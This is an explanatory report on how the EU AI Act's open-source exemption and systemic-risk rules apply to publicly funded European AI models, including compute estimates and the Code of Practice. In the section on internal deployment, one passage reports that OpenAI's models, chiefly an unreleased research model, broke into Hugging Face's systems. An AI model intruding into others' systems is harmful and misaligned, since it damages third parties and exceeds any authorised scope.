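# The EU AI Act's open-source exemption and publicly funded open AI models

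## Europe's publicly funded AI models and the law that covers them

European governments help pay for AI models through grants, prizes and free time on public supercomputers. The European Union also regulates these models through its AI Act of 2024, which treats some openly released models more lightly than closed ones. Neither the funding policy nor the Act fully settles whether a publicly funded model must be released to the public. The Act does not require anyone to publish a model, so any such duty comes from the terms of the grant, prize or compute award, and European funders have set quite different terms.

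### Weights, licences and FLOP

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Model sizes are usually given in parameters, another name for weights, so a 9-billion-parameter model has about 9 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it by further training. The developer cannot take the weights back once others have copies.

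An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence permits. Open source is narrower. Under the Act, a free and open-source licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A model that anyone can download but nobody may use commercially is therefore open-weight but not open source. Some projects also publish the training data and code, so that outsiders can check what went into the model. Funders' announcements often say only "open", which leaves these important differences unclear.

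The Act measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token (word fragment), training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A consortium with EU funding released Prelude 9B in December 2026. The model has 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*. Its training therefore took about 6 × (9 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

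That is enough to bring Prelude under the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Prelude is small by current standards, but its training compute was five times that threshold. Most language models that a European funder would back with substantial supercomputer time will also exceed it.

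### The Act in outline

The Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. All providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable ones, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU market, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the first-tier documentation duties, unless the model is a systemic-risk model.

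The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. A university consortium that posts weights online can therefore be a provider.

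### From a prize for start-ups to a frontier model

The EU's first large competition of this kind was the Large AI Grand Challenge, open for entries from 16 November 2023 to 16 January 2024. Only small and medium-sized companies could enter, and they could not form consortia. According to the European Commission's *The Large AI Grand Challenge is ongoing*, up to four winners would receive €250,000 each and 2 million hours of time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. In return, each had to train a language model from scratch with at least 30 billion parameters, following "optimal scaling laws" for the balance of model size and data. The best-known such law suggests about 20 tokens per parameter. A model of the minimum size would then need about 600 billion tokens and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is almost exactly the threshold the Commission later set for general-purpose models.

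The organisers received 94 proposals. They chose Lingua Custodia of France, Textgain of Belgium, Unbabel of Portugal and Tilde of Latvia, then found another 800,000 hours on the MareNostrum 5 machine in Barcelona for fifth-placed Multiverse Computing of Spain. According to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, published by CORDIS, the Commission's service for research results, each of the five teams could either release its model under "an open-source licence for non-commercial use" after twelve months of development or publish its research results instead.

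This condition is weak. A winner could satisfy it by publishing a research paper without releasing the weights. A winner that did release the weights could forbid commercial use, which would stop other European businesses from building products on the model. The phrase also contradicts itself by the Act's standard, since a licence that rules out commercial use does not let anyone use the model freely. The contracts may have been more precise than this one-sentence summary.

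OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of universities, research institutes, supercomputing centres and a few companies that aims to build a family of language models for all the EU's official languages. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD Silo AI of Finland is co-leader. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* lists the EU's contribution as €20.65 million and promises "openly published data, models, and training resources". This wording comes from a project description rather than a grant clause, so there is some doubt about what the EU could enforce. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* defines openness at least as broadly, with "truly open" covering data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics.

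The grant did not cover all the computing the project needed. After the first year, the consortium had secured time on four EuroHPC supercomputers (EuroHPC is the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run such machines). But the Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM* quotes the coordinator, Jan Hajič, on "significant challenges, especially in securing more compute for creating the final models". The public therefore supports these models with both money and machine time, and a condition on either could in principle govern their release.

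The consortium released its first official result, Prelude 9B, on 3 December 2026, after training it with 1,024 GPUs on the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna. The release includes the weights, intermediate versions from the training run, the training configuration and code, the logs, the evaluation results and the data from all but the final phase of training. Everything is under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification. The consortium is preparing the remaining data for publication. According to Cornelißen's *Prelude 9B* (2026), the model card also carries the summary of training data that the Act requires. The release more or less matches the funder's description.

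Prelude, the model available to the public so far, is mainly useful to developers. It is a base model, which continues text and does not hold a conversation. OpenEuroLLM warns that it has not yet been tuned to follow instructions or filtered for safety, and that it should not be used as a chatbot without further work. A version with that additional training is due within weeks. About 80% of the training mix is English, mathematics and code, and the other languages share the remaining 20%.

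The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission and EuroHPC opened on 13 February 2026, had one winner instead of four and raised the entry requirement from 30 billion parameters to 400 billion. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. The call encouraged mixture-of-experts designs, in which the model has many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The FLOP needed for training depend on the parameters in use rather than the total, so the 400-billion minimum does not by itself determine which of the Act's tiers the winner will fall into.

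The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) is vague about how the model will be released, referring to expected "open models" for public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from Cineca, the Italian supercomputing centre that hosts Leonardo, is more specific. It says the model "must", among other things, fully align with the AI Act and with open science principles, "including open weights and architecture". It also requires a private company under EU control to lead each bid, and a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a trade association's notice to its members, also lists a commitment to "broad community access to resulting models" as an eligibility condition.

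This condition is stricter than the 2023 competition's, since a company can no longer keep the weights and provide only a paper. It is still looser than OpenEuroLLM's practice because it covers the weights and architecture but not the training data or training code. None of these announcements specifies a licence, and Cineca referred applicants to a separate Guide for Applicants for the rules. The licence matters because a model can have "open weights" under terms that bar commercial use or exclude large competitors, but those terms would not qualify as "open source" in the Act's sense.

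The winner, announced on 19 June 2026, was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. By then the European Commission was using the stronger term, and in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) it promised an "open-source", "openly available" model in all 24 official EU languages. If the Commission is using "open-source" in the Act's sense, EUROPA will have to permit commercial use, including by Domyn's rivals. But the promise was made in a press release, not a contract, and the Commission has used "open" loosely before.

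Domyn builds models for closely regulated fields such as finance and defence. Its earlier models include ones with 10, 263 and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised about $1.1 billion in August 2026, roughly 90% of it as debt, to expand Colosseum, a supercomputer it built with Nvidia in southern Italy. With that much debt to repay, Domyn has a commercial interest in how its largest model is released. The public award is a year of computing, but the release condition applies to the whole model, including whatever Domyn and its partners contribute themselves.

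The most detailed news since then is second-hand, from *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign press reports. It gives the planned size as about 500 billion parameters and the expected release as 2027, under an unspecified open-source licence. Two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation are partners. Domyn released a smaller model of its own, Domyn Edge, with 4 billion parameters, on 20 October.

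### Public money for commercial laboratories

The Next Frontier AI challenge, run by Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is meant to produce companies. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* sets a goal of three European laboratories that can compete internationally after 24 months and a further round of private or public finance. The agency tells applicants not to improve existing designs and asks them for a plan to reach the market. Up to ten teams can receive up to €3 million each in the first stage, up to six can receive €8 million each in the second, and up to three can receive €15.5 million each in the last. Those maximums add up to €124.5 million, which is consistent with the €125 million total in The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. The Next Web also reported that the three winners could receive up to €1 billion in follow-on funding.

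It seems unlikely that SPRIND will require the companies in its challenge to release their weights openly, but only the contracts could confirm this. SPRIND's description of the challenge contains no open-release condition. That is weak evidence, because the description contains no intellectual-property terms at all, and those would normally be in the contract with each team. SPRIND also quotes its payments "plus VAT", which suggests that it is buying research services rather than making grants, and European public bodies that buy research in this way commonly leave the rights with the developer. In addition, two of the ten listed teams have not made their names public.

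| Programme | Public award | Required size | Published release term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI Grand Challenge (2023-24) | €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours for each of four winners; a smaller award for a fifth | At least 30 billion parameters | Open-source licence for non-commercial use, or publication of findings |
| OpenEuroLLM | €20.65 million, plus EuroHPC compute | None stated | Models, data and training resources openly published |
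| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | At least 400 billion parameters | Open weights and architecture; no licence named |
| SPRIND Next Frontier AI (2026) | Up to €26.5 million for a team that completes all three stages | None stated | None in the public description |

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work starting in the second quarter of 2027. Because it will have private investors from the beginning, the laboratory will face the same choice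 as EUROPA and SPRIND, with far more money involved.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not govern the British market, though a British developer that places a model on the EU market is a provider like any other. British funders sometimes require openness, and one current competition requires it for data. The Innovation Funding Service's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* is a competition for consortia that build tests for AI models. Each winner must deliver an openly accessible benchmark dataset and an evaluation harness (the software that runs the test) in a form that third parties can use. Each must also produce a larger, fully annotated dataset. The competition asks for details of that dataset's licence and how it can be accessed, so it could be less than fully open.

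The two British schemes closest to the EU's competitions are the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and companies time on public supercomputers, and the Sovereign AI programme, which backs British AI firms. Whether a recipient under either scheme must release its model publicly depends on the terms of the individual award. Those terms can't be inferred from the benchmark competition's rule on test data. That competition funds a shared measuring tool, which is of little use unless others can run it, whereas a company can benefit from its own model without releasing the weights.

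## What the open-source exemption removes and who qualifies

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, even if public money paid for the training. Under the current definitions, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the provider charges for it.

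### When a funded model comes under the Act

The AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6)), or to research, testing and development work on a model before it reaches the market (Article 2(8)). The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A consortium can therefore spend a year training and testing a model on a public supercomputer before it has to produce any of the documents described below, although some duties for systemic-risk models start earlier.

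Most of this protection ends at release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a first upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository as an example of placing a model on the market. Article 2(6) has no such cut-off, but it covers only models whose "sole purpose" is research. OpenEuroLLM offers Prelude 9B to anyone, including companies, and the Commission wants EUROPA's model to serve businesses and public authorities as well as scientists, so it would be hard to argue that either model exists only for research.

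A university could still argue that it does not publish models in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission assesses this case by case and refers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a non-profit can carry on a commercial activity if it supplies products in a business-related setting. In the universities' favour, the Commission dropped several small models from its reference examples when it raised its compute threshold after a consultation. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained these models purely for research, and the Commission thought the models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

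A department that posts weights alongside a paper has a decent case for the research exclusions, much stronger than that of a consortium with industrial partners and a grant to build something for European firms. In its proposal for the 2026 amendments to the Act, the European Commission promised to prioritise guidance on these exclusions because stakeholders had asked for it. A funded project that plans to upload a model would be wise to assume that the Act applies. OpenEuroLLM seems to have done so, since it published the required summary of training data with Prelude.

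A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still fall under the Act. Offering a model through a chatbot or a paid online interface places it on the market. The European Commission takes the same view of using a model internally in a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. On this reading, a start-up that never released its model but used it to write the reports it sold could be a provider.

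The law on internal use is less settled than the guidelines suggest. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) calls the question open but argues that the Act covers internal deployment unless the developer built and uses the model solely for scientific research. He relies partly on the rules for AI systems, which expressly cover supply "for own use", whereas the rules for models refer only to placing on the market. Andrš (2026) returned to the question in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. OpenAI had found that an unreleased research model played the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act's scope.

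When a consortium builds a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself. The provider is therefore probably Charles University for OpenEuroLLM and Domyn for EUROPA. A ministry would be the provider if it hired a contractor to build a model and published it under the ministry's own name. A funder that leaves the release to the grant recipient is not the provider, and neither is the website that hosts the weights.

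The European Commission treats a project that adapts an existing model as a new provider only if the change is significant. Its rough threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Prelude that would be about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. A project above the threshold has to document only its own changes. When the original provider keeps training its own model, the Commission considers the result the same model, so OpenEuroLLM can update its existing documents for the planned instruction-tuned version of Prelude.

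### The duties and the relief

Article 53(1) sets out four duties. Under point (a), the provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) or national authorities on request. The Commission expects the documentation to cover the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption, among other things. Under point (b), the provider must give companies that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.

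Point (c) requires a copyright policy, under which the provider must in particular detect and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The public summary of training content in point (d) must follow a template from the AI Office. Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they release the model. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions.

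| Duty | Model outside the exemption | Qualifying open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No |
| Information for downstream developers, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, Article 54 (non-EU providers only) | Yes | No |

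No systemic-risk model qualifies, whatever its licence.

In recital 102, one of the non-binding explanations that precede the Act's articles, the legislators gave two reasons for the relief. Open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and a provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage is already being transparent. The second reason explains why the relief covers only the documentation and representative duties. The other two duties remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it complied with copyright law, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page.

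Published weights only partly replace the technical documentation. Outsiders can run and test the model, but they cannot learn the developer's energy use or its own test results from the weights. The AI Office can still ask for this information, because the exemption does not remove the duty in Article 53(3) to cooperate with the Commission.

Only developers outside the EU have to appoint a representative, so the exemption from that duty makes no difference to a Czech or Italian developer. It matters to British bodies because the United Kingdom is a third country under the Act. A British university that makes a general-purpose model available on the EU market needs both the documentation and a representative unless its licence meets the exemption's conditions. It could instead avoid these duties by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU, though a licence with that restriction would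 almost certainly not count as open source. If a company then built the excluded model into a product for the EU market, the company would become the provider.

The wording of the exemption has not changed since 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It delayed the rules for many high-risk systems, added new prohibitions and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The European Commission's online edition of the Act labels amended passages, and Article 53(2) has no such label (European Commission, *Article 53*). Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows no change to the wording of Article 54(6), which lifts the requirement to appoint a representative.

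A separate provision, Article 2(12), exempts open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications such as chatbots, from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition or have transparency duties towards users. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, points out that this exempts only systems of minimal or no risk, which would have no obligations anyway. A project that publishes a model together with a chatbot has to check separately whether each is exempt.

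### What counts as open source

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must meet conditions on the licence, monetisation and publication. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) noted that the Act does not define "open-source", which left the Commission some room to interpret the term, as it did in its 2025 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

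A licence qualifies only if it allows access, use, modification and redistribution. Anyone interested must be able to obtain the model without payment. The provider may verify users' identities for safety or security, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It may also require users to credit it and to distribute modified versions on the same or comparable terms. The requirement on modified versions is optional. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* confirms that a licence can still qualify if it lets others sell closed versions.

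The European Commission lists several terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use
- bans on redistributing the model or its components
- a requirement for further permission once a product passes a certain number of users
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

The guidelines are less clear about restrictions meant to prevent harm. Paragraph 80 says the licence should allow use "without any restrictions" apart from those on attribution and onward distribution, but paragraph 84 permits terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

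Treating paragraph 84 as a narrow exception is the sensible way to reconcile the two. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would probably be acceptable, while a ban on training competing models would not, since its purpose is commercial. A long acceptable-use policy that mixes safety terms with terms protecting the developer's reputation is harder to judge, and the guidelines do not explain whether one excessive clause would make the provider lose the whole exemption. Apache 2.0 avoids the problem because it has no such restrictions. A developer worried enough about misuse to restrict how the model is used has to accept some legal risk or do without the exemption.

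The condition on monetisation covers more than charging for a download. In the European Commission's view, a provider monetises its model if it:

- lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses
- makes users buy support or training in order to get access
- offers the model only on its own platform, behind a payment or alongside paid advertising

A provider can still qualify if it sells optional services, including a premium version with advanced features, as long as the free model remains fully usable without them. Domyn could therefore publish EUROPA's model under Apache 2.0 and sell support and a better version.

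The guidelines let developers charge for optional support and keep the exemption, but Recital 103 of the Act denies it to components monetised through "technical support or other services", without distinguishing optional support. The guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. The recital allows developers to collect users' data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, while the guidelines allow this only for security and only without financial gain. A court could overrule the guidelines, including their more generous reading of paid support.

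A grant or an award of computing time should not count as monetisation, because it supports development and users still pay nothing for access. According to the recital, posting a model on an open repository does not count as monetisation either. Transactions between microenterprises are also exempt from the monetisation rule.

Finally, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The usage information includes at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into an AI system. Article 53(1)(b) would have required the provider to give downstream developers much of this anyway, so the exemption saves less work than the table suggests. The provider mainly avoids having to prepare the technical file for the authorities.

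The Frontier AI Grand Challenge's condition of "open weights and architecture" does not include usage information, so a winner could meet it and still not qualify for the exemption.

### A model for non-commercial use only

Suppose a Belgian university coordinates a consortium with a public grant. The consortium trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or three times the Commission's compute threshold. The university then posts the weights online for non-commercial use only. The university is probably the provider, and the upload probably places the model on the market.

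A non-commercial licence is only weak evidence that the university is not engaged in commercial activity, because the licence limits what users do with the model, while the Act's test concerns the setting in which the university supplies it. If the Act applies, the licence also rules out the exemption, because it does not allow commercial use.

The university must then meet all four duties in Article 53(1), as it would for a closed model it sold. If the documentation is missing, someone who has built an AI system on the model can complain to the Commission through the procedure described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A large fine for a university seems unlikely, since the Commission describes its approach as collaborative and proportionate, but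 the grant still has to cover the cost of the paperwork.

Switching to Apache 2.0 would remove both documentation duties, but the university would give up control over commercial use, including any chance to sell commercial licences. A winner of the 2023 Large AI Grand Challenge that released its model for non-commercial use, as the competition allowed, would have to provide the same full documentation as the university.

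### The missing training data

The French open-source consultancy inno3 argues in *Open source and AI* that the Act's definition is too weak because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to replicate the model. It also warns of "open washing", in which a company advertises a model as open while its licence restricts what people can do with it, and gives Meta's Llama as an example.

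The Commission's guidelines address most of the complaint about licences by listing terms that disqualify a model from the exemption. These include user thresholds like the one in Meta's Llama licences, which have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. Meta can still advertise such a model as open, since the guidelines govern only who gets the exemption.

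The complaint that providers can withhold their training data is stronger. The usual reply is that open-source providers must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. A detailed enough summary would help a newspaper find out whether a developer used its articles. But a researcher who wants to retrain the model, or check whether benchmark questions were in its training data, needs the data itself and usually the training code. OpenEuroLLM has released its code and most of its data for Prelude, but it would have qualified for the exemption without releasing either.

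## Systemic-risk models, the compute threshold and the Code of Practice

A systemic-risk model cannot get the open-source exemption, however open its licence. Prelude 9B is well below that tier, since its training took about a twentieth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. EUROPA's model could fall above or below that threshold.

### How a model enters the upper tier

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities cannot be measured before a model exists, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds the capabilities or impact equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from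 the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the number of business users, so a model with modest capabilities but very wide reach could qualify.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that because developers allocate compute before the main training run, they should estimate the total by then and notify if it exceeds the threshold. A consortium that has just won a year on a public supercomputer may therefore have to notify before it has trained anything. The duty arises from a plan to use that time for a large enough training run, not from the award itself.

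The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A consortium whose estimate falls below the threshold still has to track its compute, including any later fine-tuning. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It must prove this, normally with benchmark results or, before training, with forecasts of them. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end, though the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. A provider whose model the Commission has designated on the basis of the criteria can ask for a reassessment after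 six months, but must give new reasons.

The most promising argument against classifying a European public model as a systemic risk is that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so a model that would have been among the leaders in 2024 may not count as one now. This argument would be awkward for EUROPA to make to the Commission, which has advertised EUROPA's model as "designed to perform at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

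A provider cannot get an exception for a highly capable model by promising safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the provider manages them under Article 55. This seems especially reasonable for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away.

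### Estimating training compute

The annex to the guidelines gives two methods, and a provider may use either or another of its own, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For a large dense model, the approximation for training compute (C) is the one already applied to Prelude:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A dense model with 400 billion parameters reaches the threshold after 10^25 / (6 × 4 × 10^11) tokens, or about 4.2 trillion. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on more than twice as many tokens, so a dense model of the size the Frontier AI Grand Challenge asked for would almost certainly cross it.

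The Commission offers this formula only for dense models, but its general method is to count the operations performed in training. For a mixture-of-experts model, P is therefore the number of parameters used for each token. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token would cross the compute threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they run in seconds (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the share of that peak they achieve (U):

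C = N · L · H · U

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If 800 of them run for a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) at 40% utilisation, they perform 800 × (3.15 × 10^7) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

Besides the main training run, a provider must count fine-tuning, the generation of private synthetic training data (including discarded samples) and the original training of any existing weights it builds on towards the threshold. It can leave out evaluations, experiments that only informed its staff, and the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data. It can also leave out the training of a larger model whose outputs are used to train its own (distillation). A small lab could therefore use distillation to produce a very capable model while declaring little compute, which is one reason the Commission needs its power to designate models as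 posing systemic risk.

### Whether EUROPA's model will cross

EUROPA's prize includes up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, so the amount of compute depends on EuroHPC's machines. The biggest is JUPITER in Germany, one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The estimates below assume that JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-class chips and that Leonardo, LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 together add the equivalent of about 13,000 more, based on peak speed. All the estimates assume that the chips run all year at 40% utilisation.

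| Hardware | H100 equivalents | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of JUPITER alone | 600 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| 2.5% of all four machines | about 940 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 2.5% of half the time on all four machines | about 470 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| A private cluster of 6,000 Blackwell chips | about 13,600 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

The third row is there because EuroHPC shares its machines with the countries that host them and controls only about half of the time on the largest. The public award alone is therefore close to the threshold, and probably below it in practice, because Domyn will use some of the year for experiments.

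Private hardware could easily change that. FoxxeLabs' *Europe's EUROPA Consortium Wins €300M Frontier AI Challenge with Multilingual Foundation Model* reports that EUROPA also has a dedicated cluster of 6,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The source is weak, but Domyn is raising money for its own supercomputer, which makes the claim plausible. The cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks, assuming 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip.

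Domyn does not have to use all of this compute on one model. If its planned model of about 500 billion parameters uses 50 billion per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens, training would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A dense model of the same size would need ten times as much and would exceed it. EuroHPC JU (2026) expected mixture-of-experts designs, so the lower figure is realistic.

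Crossing the compute threshold still seems more likely than not. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, estimates that leading models are trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A consortium that hopes to compete with those models has good reason to train for as long as it can.

### Grants that only fine-tune an existing model

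Many smaller grants pay for adapting an existing model, and the one-third rule keeps nearly all such projects out of the systemic-risk tier. If a project fine-tunes a systemic-risk model and can neither find out nor estimate the original training compute, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Reaching that limit would take about 270 H100s running for a year. A grant for 100 H100s over three months pays for roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of the limit.

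The result can be different for a smaller original model. If its training compute is unknown and it is not a systemic-risk model, the substitute threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, and the compute from the same grant is about nine times that. The project then has the ordinary duties of a provider for its changes.

The rules also leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a public project trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the project used less than a third of the original compute, so neither the company nor the project is clearly the provider of a systemic-risk model. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission could still decide that the project had changed the model's risks significantly.

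### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Above the compute threshold, an open-source provider is no longer exempt from the duties to supply documentation and appoint a representative, and Article 55 adds duties on model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act describes these duties in only a few lines. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), drafted by independent experts, explains them in detail in three chapters.

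The Transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form and gives signatories 14 days to answer most requests from downstream developers. It does not apply to models that qualify for the open-source exemption, but the Copyright chapter does. In that chapter, signatories agree not to bypass paywalls when collecting data, to obey machine-readable opt-outs and to handle complaints from rightsholders. To address infringement by users, a developer with an open-source licence only has to warn against it in the model's documentation, so it need not add a restriction that might stop the licence from counting as open source.

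The Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Before release, a signatory must write a framework for managing risk, test the model for dangerous capabilities and send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

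The chapter also requires signatories to name the people responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking these risks. The Commission considered this part unclear enough to publish separate guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A consortium of universities and companies may find this requirement harder to meet than a single firm would, because the provider has to answer for work its partners do.

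Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove compliance, but the Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep to it, whereas other providers must explain their own methods and can expect more questions. By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Domyn had also signed, so the Code is a good guide to what EUROPA would have to do. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

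### Downloadable weights under the Code

Neither the Act nor the Code prohibits releasing the weights of a systemic-risk model, and the Code relaxes some commitments for open models. Until release, a signatory must protect the weights against threats including a team comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. This commitment ends once the weights are available for download, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. The developer of a European model less capable than the best open models would therefore avoid this expense even during training.

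A signatory can also save work by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the signatory must know it well. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and it must not have weaker safeguards or other differences that materially increase the risk. A model that passes needs no outside evaluators and no published risk summary. Domyn might find this hard to use, because it would need detailed knowledge of a suitable reference model, and another company's published weights may not provide that.

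Several other measures assume that the provider controls how people use the model.

| Measure | Weights kept private | Weights available for download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests and answers | Provider can filter all use | Users can run the model without the filters |
| Monitoring use | Provider has its own logs | Provider relies on user feedback, public forums and malware reports |
| Reporting incidents | Provider can check its records | Provider often depends on others to tell it |
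| Restricting or recalling the model | Provider can cut off access | Provider can remove only its own copies |

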